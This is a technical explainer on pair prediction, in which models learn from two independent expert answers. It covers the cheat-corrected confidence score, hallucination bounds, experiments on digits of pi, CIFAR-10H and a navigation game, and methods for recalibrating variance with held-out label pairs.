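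Resampling also changes the mix of answers. Ordinary samples from the model imitate the variety of the experts' answers, while resampling leaves out answers the model is unsure of and gives the rest more often. Search removes variety entirely, and it can't be done exactly for free text because nobody can list every possible answer. In one experiment, Johnson and colleagues approximated search by drawing 6,400 samples and keeping the most likely one that passed.

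Applying the tolerance to each answer separately is stricter than the theorem requires, since only the average of 1 − C has to stay below β. If half of a system's answers have a C of 0.99 and half have 0.93, the average of 1 − C is 4%, so the system meets a tolerance of 5%. Filtering each answer at 5% would still reject every answer with a C of 0.93. A user who cares only about the overall rate can lower the cutoff for C so that the system answers more questions, but this permits a higher rate on the less certain answers.

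### A digit the model has not learned

Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of pi". The expert answers came from a program that chose at random among true statements about the digit, such as its value, its spelling or whether it is even. Early digits came up much more often than late ones, and the model did not learn digit 2,506. The table shows four of its guesses about that digit, with the natural logarithms of the two scores. The last column gives the number of digits from 0 to 9 for which each statement is true.

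| Answer | log p₁ | log p₂ | C | True of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That's spelled S E V E N" | −6.109 | −3.747 | 0.094 | 1 digit |
| "That is spelled with 5 letters" | −5.281 | −4.020 | 0.28 | 3 digits |
| "That's the number six" | −4.649 | −3.403 | 0.29 | 1 digit |
| "That's an even number" | −3.671 | −3.042 | 0.53 | 5 digits |

For "That's spelled S E V E N", p₁ is about 0.0022 and p₂ is about 0.024. Seeing the answer once makes it more than ten times as likely to appear again, and C is the inverse of that factor, e^(−6.109 + 3.747) = 0.094. The model therefore has little basis for the claim, and all three rules would reject it unless the tolerance were above 90%.

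Even after the peek, the probability of this exact sentence is only about 2%. It is low because the wording of replies varies, not because the digit is in doubt. The program that played the experts opened a reply with "That's" about 22% of the time and then spelled out the digit about 13% of the time, so if the digit were 7, it would produce this sentence in only about 3% of its replies.

Dividing by p₂ removes the effect of the wording. Let t be the probability that a statement is true, given what the model has learned, and let w be the probability that an expert chooses that exact statement if it is true. Before the peek, the model should give the statement probability t × w. After the peek, it should give probability w, because the experts never say anything false and so the statement must be true. Dividing the first probability by the second gives t.

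This explains why the vaguer claim scores higher. A model with no information about the digit would assign "seven" a probability of one in ten and "even" a probability of one in two, and the measured values of C are close to these. The five-letter answer is true of 3, 7 and 8, and its C of 0.28 is close to three in ten. The score for "six" is well above one in ten, as expected if the model assigned 6 a higher probability than the other digits.

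Ranking by raw probability would put some answers in the wrong order. The model had learned that digit 236 is 8, yet it gave the correct reply "Sure, that is spelled with 5 letters" a p₁ of only about 0.008, compared with 0.025 for "That's an even number" about the digit it had not learned. C ranks them correctly, at 0.93 for the first reply and 0.53 for the second. V would not help either. It is only about 0.00005 for "That's spelled S E V E N" because both scores are tiny.

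With a high enough tolerance, the rules let vague guesses through. At 50%, "That's an even number" passes and the more specific claims in the table fail. At 5%, all of these fail, but "Reply hazy, try again" should pass. The experts in this experiment gave that reply 1% of the time, whatever the digit, so a calibrated model would give it a probability of 0.01 both before and after the peek, and its C would be 1. On an unlearned digit, resampling would discard guesses until this reply came up, so the model would decline to answer without anyone having marked the reply as special.

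One guess about digit 2,506 was the garbled "That's spelled E two". Its log-probability fell from −11.261 to −19.752 after the peek, which gives a C of about 4,900. A calibrated model cannot produce a C above 1, so the guarantees do not apply to this answer, and a rule that rejects only low values of C would accept it. Johnson and colleagues therefore advise keeping an answer only if C is within β of 1 in either direction. This is a practical fix, but the theorems still require exact calibration. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) defines a measure of how far a model is from exact calibration on yes-or-no questions, and later work offers ways to correct for miscalibration.

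### What a passing answer can still get wrong

Even with perfect calibration, the guarantee is an average over inputs. "At most 5%" describes the group of scans that the model treats alike. It can't describe one particular scan, because either some doctors would order a cast for that scan or none would.

The errors may also be concentrated in a recognizable set of patients. Suppose every doctor would order a cast for 95% of the scans in a group and none would for the other 5%. For "cast", p₁ is 0.95 and p₂ is 1, so C is 0.95, and filtering at a tolerance of 5% lets the answer through. If the 5% are all young children, whose growing bones the model mistakes for broken ones, the model is wrong about every child in the group. The guarantee covers any selection of cases made from the model's predictions but not a selection by age, so it still holds.

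An answer can also pass the test when few experts would give it. Suppose that for each scan in a group of sprains, one doctor in a hundred would order a cast. If the model has learned this, p₁ and p₂ are both 0.01 and C is 1. Filtering would then answer "cast" for about one patient in a hundred. Search would avoid this by choosing the more likely answer.

For a short list of answers, the user can also require a minimum p₁. This does not work for free text, where good answers have low probabilities too.

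Cantelli's inequality can give some warning of rare answers as well. For any t below p₁, the share of inputs on which the true probability of y is t or less is at most

V / (V + (p₁ − t)²)

In the mixed group, with "cast" as the answer and t at 0.2, the bound is 0.16/0.32, or one half, which is exactly the share of scans for which only one doctor in five would order a cast. The ordinary bound, with t at 0, does not cover these scans, because some doctors would order a cast for each of them.

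A high C also doesn't mean the experts are right. If all the doctors misread a certain kind of fracture in the same way, a model that has learned to repeat their mistake will have a C of 1 for the wrong answer.

The bound can also be much too pessimistic. Every coin in the bag of 0.9 and 0.1 coins can land heads, but C is 0.61 for heads, so the bound allows heads to be impossible for up to 39% of the coins.

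But the model can't rule out the worse possibility. In another bag, 39% of the coins might never land heads, while the other 61% land heads 82% of the time. A coin from this bag would land heads half the time and twice in a row 41% of the time, just like a coin from the original bag. Any lower bound computed from p₁ and p₂ alone would be wrong for this second bag.

At a tolerance of 5%, all three rules would refuse to name either side for the original coins. Distrusting the model is reasonable here because its prediction is off by 0.4 for every coin, but it is not at risk of naming an impossible outcome. Johnson and colleagues suggest that C can still serve as a general measure of uncertainty in such cases, though it will probably overstate the chance of a statistical hallucination.

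In free text, uncertainty about style can have the same effect. Suppose experts would give a certain sentence with probability 0.3 for half of the questions in a group and 0.1 for the other half, and the model can't tell which half a question is in. Then p₁ is 0.2, p₂ is 0.25 and C is 0.8. The sentence is never a hallucination, but a rule with a 5% tolerance rejects it. Methods that group answers by meaning can ignore wording differences that don't matter for the task. C counts every difference because the model has no information about which ones matter.

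Long answers make this worse. If the model's uncertainty about each part of an answer is independent of the other parts, the values of C for the parts multiply. Ten parts with a C of 0.99 each give about 0.90 for the whole answer, which fails at a tolerance of 5% even if the model is unsure only about how an expert would phrase each part.

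## How well did pair prediction work in its first experiments?

Johnson and colleagues introduced pair prediction at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024 and tested it on four problems: a one-dimensional curve, photographs labelled by people, statements about the digits of π, and a navigation game. For all but the photographs, a program generated the expert answers, so the researchers knew the true answer distribution exactly.

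### A curve the models could not follow

In the first problem, each input x is a number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and its label is 0 or 1. The true probability of a 1 rises and falls with x. Its main wave repeats about every 0.05 units near zero and about every 0.8 units farther out. The training set had 25,000 inputs with two labels each.

The pair predictor was a small neural network with the two outputs that Johnson and colleagues recommend for yes-or-no labels. They compared it with three other methods:

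- An ensemble of eight networks, which measures uncertainty by how much the networks disagree.
- A Gaussian process classifier, which starts from an assumption about how smooth the curve is and reports how much the curves that still fit the data vary.
- Evidential deep learning, which trains a network to output a distribution over possible probabilities, using a penalized loss of the kind that Bengs and colleagues criticize.

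These methods trained on the same 50,000 labels but treated the two labels of an input as separate examples.

Near x = 0, the ensemble and the Gaussian process failed to fit the fast wave, yet their estimated uncertainty was low. The evidential network fitted the curve well around x = 2, but its estimated uncertainty there was high. The pair predictor also underfitted near zero, but its estimated variance was high there and low between 1 and 3, where its predictions were accurate. All four methods were close to calibrated in the ordinary sense, so a standard calibration check would not have exposed the other three methods' poor uncertainty estimates.

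The comparison depends partly on the settings. Johnson and colleagues set the Gaussian process to expect a curve that varies over distances of about 0.15. A value of 0.05 fitted the data better, though still imperfectly. They say they chose 0.15 to emphasize that the method's variance does not reveal a wrong assumption. For the evidential network, none of the several penalty weights they tried let it detect underfitting.

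The pair predictor was overconfident beyond x = 3, where only about 34 of the 25,000 training inputs would be expected to fall. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a randomly chosen curve made of straight segments, the pair predictor was again the best at estimating its own error overall but was overconfident below x = −3. The researchers point out that pair prediction detects underfitting and does not directly detect unfamiliar inputs.

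### Photographs with more than fifty labels

The second experiment used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes such as "cat" and "dog". More than 50 people labelled each photograph. The model had to predict what share of them chose each class, so any disagreement among them was part of the correct answer.

CIFAR-10H has only 10,000 photographs, so all the models first trained on CIFAR-10N, which has three labels for each of 50,000 other photographs. The models then trained on half of CIFAR-10H, and Johnson and colleagues tested them on the other 5,000 photographs. They chose the training settings by how well each model predicted the annotators' labels, not by how accurate its uncertainty estimates were, because someone with ordinary training data could not measure that accuracy.

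The main score, ECE-2, is the calibration error of the variance estimate. It measures how closely the variance V that a method reports for a class matches the squared gap between the predicted probability and the true one. The true probability is unknown even with 50 labels, but the squared gap can be estimated without bias:

(predicted probability)² − 2 × (predicted probability) × (share of annotators who chose the class) + (share of pairs of different annotators who both chose it)

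For example, suppose a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.70 and 40 of 50 annotators choose it. The share of pairs that agree on "cat" is (40 × 39)/(50 × 49), or about 0.637, so the estimate is 0.49 − 1.12 + 0.637, or about 0.007. Squaring the difference between 0.70 and 0.80 would give 0.010. That method gives results that are too high on average, because the share of the 50 annotators who choose "cat" differs from the true probability by chance.

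With 5,000 photographs and ten classes, there are 50,000 of these estimates. The researchers sorted them by reported variance and divided them into 100 bins of 500. In each bin, they took the absolute difference between the average reported variance and the average estimated squared gap. ECE-2 is the average of these differences over the bins, multiplied by the number of classes, so a perfect score is zero.

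The table shows the results for the original photographs and for a harder version of the task. "Reported" is the average variance the method reported, and "actual" is the average squared gap, both summed over the classes. All numbers are averages over eight training runs.

| Method | ECE-2 | Reported | Actual | ECE-2 (harder) | Reported (harder) | Actual (harder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair predictor, SNGP network | 0.009 | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.011 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
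| Pair predictor, ordinary network | 0.018 | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.022 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.039 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.134 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.112 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Epinet | 0.056 | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Single network, p(1 − p) | 0.076 | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.521 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.377 | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.387 | 0.031 | 0.418 |

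SNGP is a network designed to preserve the distances between inputs, with an output layer that approximates a Gaussian process. Epinet, the method of Osband and colleagues, adds a small network with a random input and measures how much the prediction changes as that input varies.

On the original photographs, the ensemble estimated its squared error at about a quarter of the actual value, and SNGP at about a tenth. The estimate from the pair predictor built on an SNGP network was almost exactly right on average, and the one built on an ordinary network estimated its error at about three quarters of the actual value. Results varied little between training runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.002 in the pair predictors' ECE-2.

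The single network's estimate of the squared error, p(1 − p), is the total uncertainty, so it would be right only if annotators never disagreed about a photograph. The estimate was more than twice the actual squared error. If the network was well calibrated, the excess of 0.077 came from disagreement among the annotators, which made up over half of the total uncertainty.

The evidential network's poor score of 0.377 has a different cause, mostly bad predictions combined with a variance too small to account for them. Its penalty pushed the predictions toward equal probabilities for all ten classes, including classes that no annotator chose, and its variance estimate for any one class could not exceed about 0.022.

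Predicting pairs barely reduced accuracy. The SNGP pair predictor picked the correct class for 94.9% of the photographs, the same as the ensemble and the ordinary SNGP. An ordinary network trained to predict pairs reached 93.6%, compared with 93.9% for a single network trained in the usual way. The ordinary network that predicted pairs estimated its own error more accurately than the ensemble did, but its actual squared error was higher (0.068 compared with 0.053).

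### Making the photographs harder

For the harder version, Johnson and colleagues changed the task in two ways. First, they split each class into three, so that "dog" became "dog-1", "dog-2" and "dog-3", and assigned the subclass at random with fixed probabilities. This added variation that no model could remove. Second, they rearranged the pixels in the centre of every photograph in the same way, leaving a four-pixel border unchanged. A model could in principle undo the rearrangement, so this change kept the true answer distribution the same and added only epistemic difficulty.

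From the first task to the second, the ensemble's squared error rose from 0.053 to 0.148, but its reported variance stayed at 0.014. The SNGP pair predictor's reported variance rose from 0.054 to 0.153, in line with its error. A user who relied on the ensemble's reported variance would not have noticed that its predictions were less accurate on the second task.

Testing each change separately shows that the ensemble's variance stayed the same partly by coincidence. Scrambling the pixels doubled the reported variance to 0.028, while the actual error rose more than fivefold to 0.289. Splitting the classes then cut both numbers roughly in half, because dividing a gap in probability among three subclasses makes the sum of the squared gaps smaller. So the ensemble's variance did rise in response to the scrambling, but far too little. These results come from single training runs, though the differences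 are large.

Pair prediction had its largest advantage when the annotators' answers varied a lot and the model also had a lot left to learn. With scrambled pixels alone, p(1 − p) had an ECE-2 of 0.051, slightly better than the 0.056 of the pair predictor with an ordinary network. Most of the uncertainty on this task was epistemic, so p(1 − p) was nearly correct in treating all of it as epistemic. The SNGP pair predictor did better than both, at 0.029. With split classes alone, the models' actual errors were small, and SNGP and the ensemble scored 0.017 and 0.020, not far behind the pair predictors' 0.009 and 0.010.

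The CIFAR-10H experiment does not show how well the pair predictor would do with exactly two labels per photograph, which limits how far its scores apply to someone who wants to collect paired labels and use them to abstain. At each training step, the researchers drew two labels at random from the 50 or more available for each photograph, so over many passes the model saw many different pairs for the same photograph. All the methods had this benefit. The one-dimensional problem did use exactly two labels per input.

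ECE-2 also does not measure how well a method ranks photographs. In principle, a method that assigned the same variance to every photograph and class could get a perfect ECE-2 by matching the average error, but it would be useless for deciding when to abstain. An ensemble that estimated every variance at a quarter of its correct value would get a bad ECE-2 but rank the photographs perfectly. Johnson and colleagues did not report selective risk at different levels of coverage for the photographs, so the table does not show whether abstaining on high pair variance would have avoided more errors than abstaining on low confidence.

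### True and false statements about π

The experiment on π did test abstention. The model, which the previous section used to illustrate the cheat-corrected confidence C, was a transformer (the kind of network used in most language models) with 19 million parameters. Johnson and colleagues trained it from scratch for 50,000 steps, with 1,024 examples per step, each containing a question and two independent answers. Based on the formula for sampling the questions, the model would see digit 236 about 9,000 times during training and digit 2,506 only about 25 times. The experts' answers were equally varied for both digits.

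After training the model, the researchers drew 120 statements from it for each of the first 3,000 digits, or 360,000 in all. They had written the rules that generated the experts' answers, so they could check whether an expert could ever make each statement about that digit. A statement that no expert could make was a statistical hallucination.

The experiments first tested the bound from the previous section, which limits the share of hallucinations to 1 − C. When statements were sorted into bins by C, the share of hallucinations was usually slightly below the bound, so the bound was also a good estimate of the share. The task favours this result. The bound is exact when a sentence's true probability has only one value besides zero, and this holds here because the experts use a given sentence equally often for every digit of which it is true. Ordinary writing would often not meet this condition.

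The researchers then ranked the statements in several ways and measured the hallucination rate among the top-ranked ones as they let more of them through. They compared C with three alternatives:

- The total log-probability of the statement.
- The log-probability per token, which adjusts for the length of the statement. (A token is a piece of text, here usually a word or letter.)
- Clustering by meaning, which takes 10 or 120 statements about the same digit and scores each by how many of the others are equivalent to it.

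At a given level of coverage, ranking by C produced a similar or lower hallucination rate than the alternatives.

The clustering method may have been weaker than necessary. Its lookup table treated "That is three" and "Sure, it's the number 3" as equivalent, but not "That is three" and "It's spelled T H R E E", although both statements in the second pair are true only of the digit 3. A method that recognized that such statements support each other might have ranked the statements better, but it would also have needed more knowledge of the task.

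### Confidence values above 1

Like the garbled answer about digit 2,506, a statement about digit 236 had a C above 1, which is impossible if the model is calibrated. Its C was about 15,000. The model had learned that this digit is 8, and almost all its answers were correct, but in one sample it answered that the digit "is spelled with 8 letters". The log-probability of this answer was −8.958 before the peek and −18.563 after it.

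No digit from 0 to 9 has a name with eight letters, so no expert in the training data gave this answer, and the model was never trained to predict what a second expert would say after it. The model instead used what it had learned about the digit to predict a correct second answer, which made a repeat of the mistake extremely unlikely. To be calibrated, its first prediction would have needed to be as accurate as its second. Johnson and colleagues think the underlying difficulty is achieving calibration over all possible pairs of sentences.

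Statements with a C between 1 and 2 were mostly true. For example, the correct answer "Sure, that's spelled E I G H T" had a C of about 1.2. Extremely high values usually came from false statements, so a rule that trusted high values of C without limit would do worst when the user set the strictest threshold, because only these outliers would be left.

For their main comparison, the researchers ranked statements by |1 − C|, the measure they recommend in practice. At a tolerance of 5%, this also rejects the correct spelling of "eight", whose C is about 0.2 away from 1. They also tried treating a C of 1.2 like its inverse, about 0.83, which would reject this answer at the same tolerance. They proposed |1 − C| after seeing these failures, so the π results are weaker evidence for it than a test on a new task would be.

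### Finding a way around the lake

The fourth experiment tested whether a model can detect that it lacks information its experts had. In the game Frozen Lake, a player crosses a grid to a goal on the far side of a lake. One of the lake's nine squares is unsafe in each round. Going straight across the middle earns 20 points, and going around earns 19.

The experts were programs that always received the location of the unsafe square and never stepped there. They varied their routes but took better ones more often. Johnson and colleagues trained a transformer with 85 million parameters to imitate pairs of expert routes from the same round. The model's input showed the unsafe square in half of the examples and marked every lake square as possibly unsafe in the rest.

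If a model trained on single routes could not observe the hazard, it would learn that experts often cross the lake and would do the same, sometimes stepping on the unsafe square. A pair predictor can detect this missing information because the first expert's route helps predict the second's. When the first expert crosses at a certain place, the squares on that route must be safe, so the second expert is more likely to cross there too.

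The earlier bound indicates roughly how strong this signal should be if each of the nine squares is equally likely to be unsafe. A straight crossing uses three squares, so in a third of the rounds no expert would take it, and a calibrated C can be at most 2/3. Even a route that touches only one lake square can have a C of at most 8/9. Both routes would fail at the 5% tolerance the researchers used.

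The first experiments tested two of the decision rules, resampling and an approximate version of search. When the model could see the hazard, its routes resembled the experts', and the most likely route crossed the lake. When the hazard was hidden, both rules kept only the routes around the lake. The model avoided unsafe moves even though it had never seen an expert make one.

Because the tolerance was strict, the resampling rule occasionally rejected safe routes even when the hazard was visible. Johnson and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept, and their evidence consists of example routes. They don't report the overall rate of unsafe routes with and without the correction, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Every round of the game also had a safe alternative, and a model would have to abstain on a task without one.

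### Larger models and unfamiliar inputs

None of these experiments used a large pretrained language model. The largest model had 85 million parameters and learned only to move around a small grid. The only text came from a short set of rules; each statement contained one fact, and the experts were never wrong. Johnson and colleagues were optimistic that the method would scale, and suggested that collecting paired answers for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) might be easier than adapting other uncertainty methods to large models. They left this for future work.

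A brief search for later work found no independent replication of the four experiments and no test of paired expert answers on a large pretrained language model. Ahdritz and colleagues tested a generalization of the method to more than two labels on image classification, and another group adapted the method to predict quantities.

*Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) adapts pair prediction to answers that are real numbers, such as the lift on a wing. A table of all possible pairs is impractical for such answers, so the researchers use the covariance between the two numbers in a pair. If the pair predictor is calibrated, this covariance equals the variance of the true average answer among the inputs the model cannot distinguish. To estimate it, the researchers draw answers from the model, feed each one back in, and measure how the next prediction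 changes.

The first experiment shows why the second answer has to be a new one. It used 1,000 generated inputs between −6 and 6, each with two noisy measurements, and most of the noise was at inputs near zero. A network trained on these pairs predicted a large covariance only outside the range of the training data. When each pair instead repeated a single measurement, the predicted covariance peaked near zero, where the noise was. A copied answer always agrees with the original, so the network could no longer distinguish noise from what it had not learned. In a further test with real pairs, changing the amount of noise did not affect the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

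Foglia and colleagues also tested the method on real measurements under conditions missing from the training data. They measured the forces on a wing section in a wind tunnel, trained the model on data from four air speeds between 7.3 and 14.1 metres per second, and tested it at 4.7. The average size of the covariance rose from 0.0009 on the training data to 0.0117 at the new speed, while the share of variation the model explained fell from 99% to 83%. But the covariance at the new speed varied widely across five training runs, with a spread of 0.0098.

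Recordings of drone noise gave steadier results. The propellers had two to five blades, and the researchers left one type at a time out of the training data. Compared with the training data, the covariance was 49% higher for three-bladed propellers, which fall between types the model had seen, and 139% higher for two-bladed ones, which lie at the edge of the range. The model's predictions were also worse for the two-bladed propellers.

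These results are more encouraging about unfamiliar inputs than the one-dimensional experiment, in which the pair predictor was overconfident outside its training data. The theorems require calibration, so, as Foglia and colleagues acknowledge, they give no guarantee outside the training distribution. The experiments used small networks. They also did not compare the covariance with an ensemble or any other method on the wing or the drones, so it is unclear whether paired measurements gave a better warning than a less demanding method would have.

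## What can be done when the predictor is poorly calibrated or more labels are available?

The guarantees for pair prediction assume exact calibration, but the values of C above 1 in the π experiment show that trained models can be miscalibrated. A hospital can measure the miscalibration by keeping some scans with two labels each out of training. It can also use these pairs to correct a model's variance estimates, even if the model learned only from single labels.

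### Checking a model with held-out pairs

Let p be the model's predicted probability of "cast" for a held-out scan, q the true probability, and y₁ and y₂ the two doctors' labels. Johnson and colleagues multiply the two residuals:

(y₁ − p) × (y₂ − p)

Each residual averages q − p. Because the doctors answer independently, the product of two doctors' residuals averages (q − p)², the squared gap between the prediction and the truth. Squaring a single residual would not work, because (y₁ − p)² averages (q − p)² + q(1 − q), which includes the doctors' disagreement.

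For a prediction of 0.5, the product is 0.25 if the doctors agree and −0.25 if they don't. It therefore averages 0 in case A (ambiguous scans) and 0.25 in case B (clear scans the model can't tell apart). The calculation also works for a miscalibrated model. If the model predicts 0.7 for scans on which doctors split evenly, the product is 0.09 for a quarter of the pairs, 0.49 for another quarter and −0.21 for the remaining half. The average is 0.04, which is the square of the difference between 0.7 and 0.5.

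Johnson and colleagues use this product in their Algorithm 1, which corrects the variance estimate V of any model for yes-or-no questions:

1. For each held-out scan, let v be the larger of V and a small minimum ε.
2. Divide the product of the residuals by v.
3. Compute a confidence interval for the mean of these ratios and keep its upper limit, γ.

A γ of 4 means that the squared gap could be up to four times as large as reported, on average. The corrected interval uses γv in place of V. According to their Theorem 4.6, with probability at least 1 − α over the draw of the held-out pairs,

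probability that |p − q| ≥ √(γv/β) is at most β

for a randomly drawn new scan and any β between 0 and 1. Here α is the failure rate of the confidence interval in step 3.

The proof is the same as for the earlier interval, but applied to (q − p)²/v, whose mean is at most γ unless the confidence interval failed. It does not require the model to be calibrated or the true probabilities to follow any pattern. Barber's impossibility result does not apply because each held-out scan has two labels.

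In the earlier coin example, a V of 0.0001 gave an interval from 45.5% to 54.5%. If γ is 4, the interval doubles in width and runs from about 41% to 59%.

The failure rate β applies to all new scans together. If the model answers on only half of them, all the failures could fall in that half, so a 5% failure rate overall could be 10% among the answered scans. To avoid this, the hospital can fix its abstention rule first and then run the algorithm only on held-out scans that the rule accepts. Rescaling by γ also cannot improve a rule that abstains on a fixed share of scans, chosen for having the highest V, because γ stretches every interval by the same factor and does not change which scans those are.

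The algorithm can also need a lot of data. The ratios in step 2 can be as large as 1/ε, so the confidence interval must allow for rare extreme values. If ε is 0.0004 and α is 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, adds about 7 to the observed mean with a million pairs and about 68 with 10,000. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, the intervals would be about 2.8 times too wide with a million pairs and 8 times too wide with 10,000. Johnson and colleagues obtained considerably tighter limits with a newer method based on betting, which tests a list of candidate means and rejects those inconsistent with the data.

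They tried the algorithm on the one-dimensional curve from their first experiment. Their main example used a million held-out pairs, forty times the number of training inputs, which was feasible because a program generated the labels. The results depended heavily on ε. With ε = 0.001², the pair predictor's imperfect calibration made γ so large that the intervals were useless. With ε = 0.5², the largest variance a probability can have, the intervals had the same width everywhere, regardless of the model's estimates. The theorem holds for both settings, but an interval of constant width can be too wide in some regions and too narrow in others.

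### Repairing a model's variance

A correction that varies between predictions can do more than γ. In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues at Spotify develop one for yes-or-no questions. The correction works with any model that gives a predicted probability m and a variance σ², such as an ensemble.

Take all the scans that receive the same m and σ². Let η₁ be the average of q over these scans and η₂ the average of q². The model is second-order calibrated if η₁ = m and η₂ = m² + σ², so the paper defines the second-order calibration error as

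average of |η₁ − m| + average of |η₂ − (m² + σ²)|

Held-out pairs provide evidence about both terms, because y₁ has mean q and y₁y₂ has mean q². For example, if every network in an ensemble predicts 50% for the scans in case B, then m is 0.5 and σ² is 0. Both doctors order a cast for half of the scans, so η₂ is 0.5, but m² + σ² is 0.25, which leaves a calibration error of 0.25. The same predictions have no calibration error in case A.

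A neural network rarely produces exactly the same two numbers twice, so there may be only one pair of labels for each combination of m and σ². Without added structure, no method can estimate the error reliably for every possible data distribution. Ciosek and colleagues add a little random noise to both outputs, drawn from the hyperbolic secant, a bell-shaped curve whose width is set by a number h. The noise mixes neighbouring outputs, so η₁ and η₂ vary smoothly enough for polynomials to approximate them very well. The procedure then fits one polynomial to predict y₁ from the noisy outputs and another to predict y₁y₂.

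With n pairs, the expected error of the resulting estimate is at most a constant times (log n)^(3/2)/√n. Ciosek and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than a constant times 1/√n in the worst case. They don't know whether the extra logarithmic factor in the first rate is necessary. If we ignore that factor, quadrupling the number of pairs halves the error.

Sorting the outputs into a fixed number of bins gives the same 1/√n rate, but it measures calibration only at the level of the bins. If the bins become finer as the data grow, the error typically shrinks like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many pairs.

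These guarantees apply only to the noisy model, so the hospital has to deploy that version, and the same scan can get slightly different outputs on different runs. Ciosek and colleagues advise choosing the largest h that does not noticeably harm performance, but the noise can obscure small variances. When h is 1/64, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.025, while a variance must be 0.0005 or less to place the true probability within 0.1 for 95% of inputs.

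The proof also has little bearing on datasets of realistic size. For 20,000 pairs and an h of 1/64, it requires polynomials with about 2.6 million coefficients. Ciosek and colleagues used 169 in one experiment with those settings, so the evidence for the practical version comes from experiments.

Second-order Platt scaling uses the fitted polynomials to repair a model. Ordinary Platt scaling uses held-out labels to fit a curve that turns a model's scores into better-calibrated probabilities. The second-order version replaces m with the fitted η₁ and σ² with the fitted η₂ − η₁². If an ensemble gives the same outputs to all the scans in the earlier mixed group, where y₁ averages 0.6 and y₁y₂ averages 0.52, the corrected prediction is 0.6 with a variance of 0.52 − 0.6² = 0.16, whatever the ensemble's original variance. The corrected model's calibration error shrinks towards zero at the same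 rate as the estimation error.

Unlike γ, this correction can change the order of the scans, but it can't separate scans that receive the same outputs. Suppose an ensemble gives a prediction of 50% and a variance of zero to equal numbers of scans from cases A and B. Both doctors order a cast for 37.5% of these scans, so the corrected variance is 0.375 − 0.25 = 0.125 for each. This is the correct average variance, but it doesn't help the hospital decide which of these scans to refer.

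### How well the repair worked

Ciosek and colleagues first tested how quickly their estimates of the calibration error improved with more data, using up to 50,000 generated pairs. Each tenfold increase in data cut the polynomial method's error about fivefold, and cut the error of binning and local averaging by a factor of roughly two to three and a half.

They then recalibrated a deliberately bad ensemble of 20 networks, all trained on the same 24 examples. Second-order Platt scaling with 20,000 pairs raised the correlation between the ensemble's variance and the true variance from 0.10 to 0.74, and reduced the second-order calibration error from 0.37 to 0.04. But someone with 20,000 pairs would have little reason to keep an ensemble trained on 24 examples, and the researchers did not compare the recalibrated ensemble with a pair predictor trained on the same 20,000 pairs.

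A third experiment simulated a clinic that chooses which borderline patients to refer to specialists. The net benefit of referring a patient with true probability q was 2(q − 0.5)² − 0.06, where 0.06 is the referral cost. Referring an ambiguous patient, with q near 0.5, therefore lost about 0.06. Other patients had a hidden subtype that put q near 0.12 or 0.88, and referring one of them gained about 0.23.

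The uncorrected model correctly gave the second group a higher variance than the first, but estimated it at about 0.06 when the true variance was about 0.145. It therefore estimated the benefit of referral at 2 × 0.06 − 0.06 = 0.06. If the clinic required an estimated benefit above 0.06, it turned away most of the patients it should have referred. With second-order Platt scaling, the clinic's results stayed close to the best possible. But the formula already subtracts the cost of referral, so the natural policy is to refer anyone with an estimated benefit above zero. The uncorrected model did just as well under that policy, so the correction helped only when the clinic wanted an extra margin.

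The last experiment used real labels from a public dataset of 300 items about the weather, each with votes from 20 crowd workers. The task was to pick 5% of the items for an audit, looking for those on which two new workers would disagree. Second-order Platt scaling found 46.4 disagreements per 100 audited items, compared with 30.9 for ordinary recalibration of the same two scores and 49.8 for a ranking based on all the votes. The scores did not come from a trained model. The researchers generated them so that neither score alone could separate ambiguous items from clear ones, but the two together could. They also used part of the data to choose settings that gave their method a large advantage. The result shows that the method can find such a pattern in real votes, but not how often a real model's outputs contain one.

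### More than two labels per input

Two tosses per coin cannot tell apart the three bags of coins described earlier. The table shows what happens with more tosses.

| Bag | Two heads in two tosses | Three heads in three tosses | Two heads and two tails in four tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half 0.9 coins, half 0.1 coins | 41% | 36.5% | 4.9% |
| 36% fair, 32% always heads, 32% always tails | 41% | 36.5% | 13.5% |
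| 39% never heads, 61% heads with probability 0.82 | 41% | 33.6% | 8.0% |

A third toss separates the last bag from the other two, and a fourth separates all three. With four tosses, we can also prove that every coin in the first bag can land heads, which we could not do with the bound based on C. The frequencies of the outcomes determine the average of (q − 0.1)²(q − 0.9)² over the bag. For the first bag this average is zero, so every coin must have a q of 0.1 or 0.9.

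In a December 2024 paper, published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025, Ahdritz and colleagues develop this idea for any number k of independent labels per input. They call a model k-th order calibrated if, within each group, it correctly predicts how often each combination of k labels occurs, ignoring their order. With k = 1 this is ordinary calibration, and with k = 2 it is the calibration of a pair predictor. As k grows, k-th order calibration approaches higher-order calibration, in which the model correctly predicts the whole spread of true answer distributions within each group.

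They also prove how fast this happens. If a model is k-th order calibrated to within an error of ε, it is higher-order calibrated to within

ε + (number of possible answers)/(2√k)

They measure this error by matching the predicted answer distributions with the true ones as closely as possible and adding up the differences in probability over all the answers. For a yes-or-no question, 100 labels per input reduce the second term to 0.1, which corresponds to an average difference of 0.05 in the probability of "cast". With ten classes, the same bound requires 2,500 labels per input.

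Smaller values of k are still useful, because k labels on a yes-or-no question determine the first k moments of the true probability q, which are the averages of q, q², ..., qᵏ. More moments allow narrower intervals. For example, if half the coins in a bag land heads with probability 0.6 and half with probability 0.4, the true probabilities are all 0.5 ± 0.1. If the moments are known exactly, an interval that covers 95% of the coins is 0.5 ± 0.45 with two labels per coin, 0.5 ± 0.21 with four and 0.5 ± 0.13 with ten.

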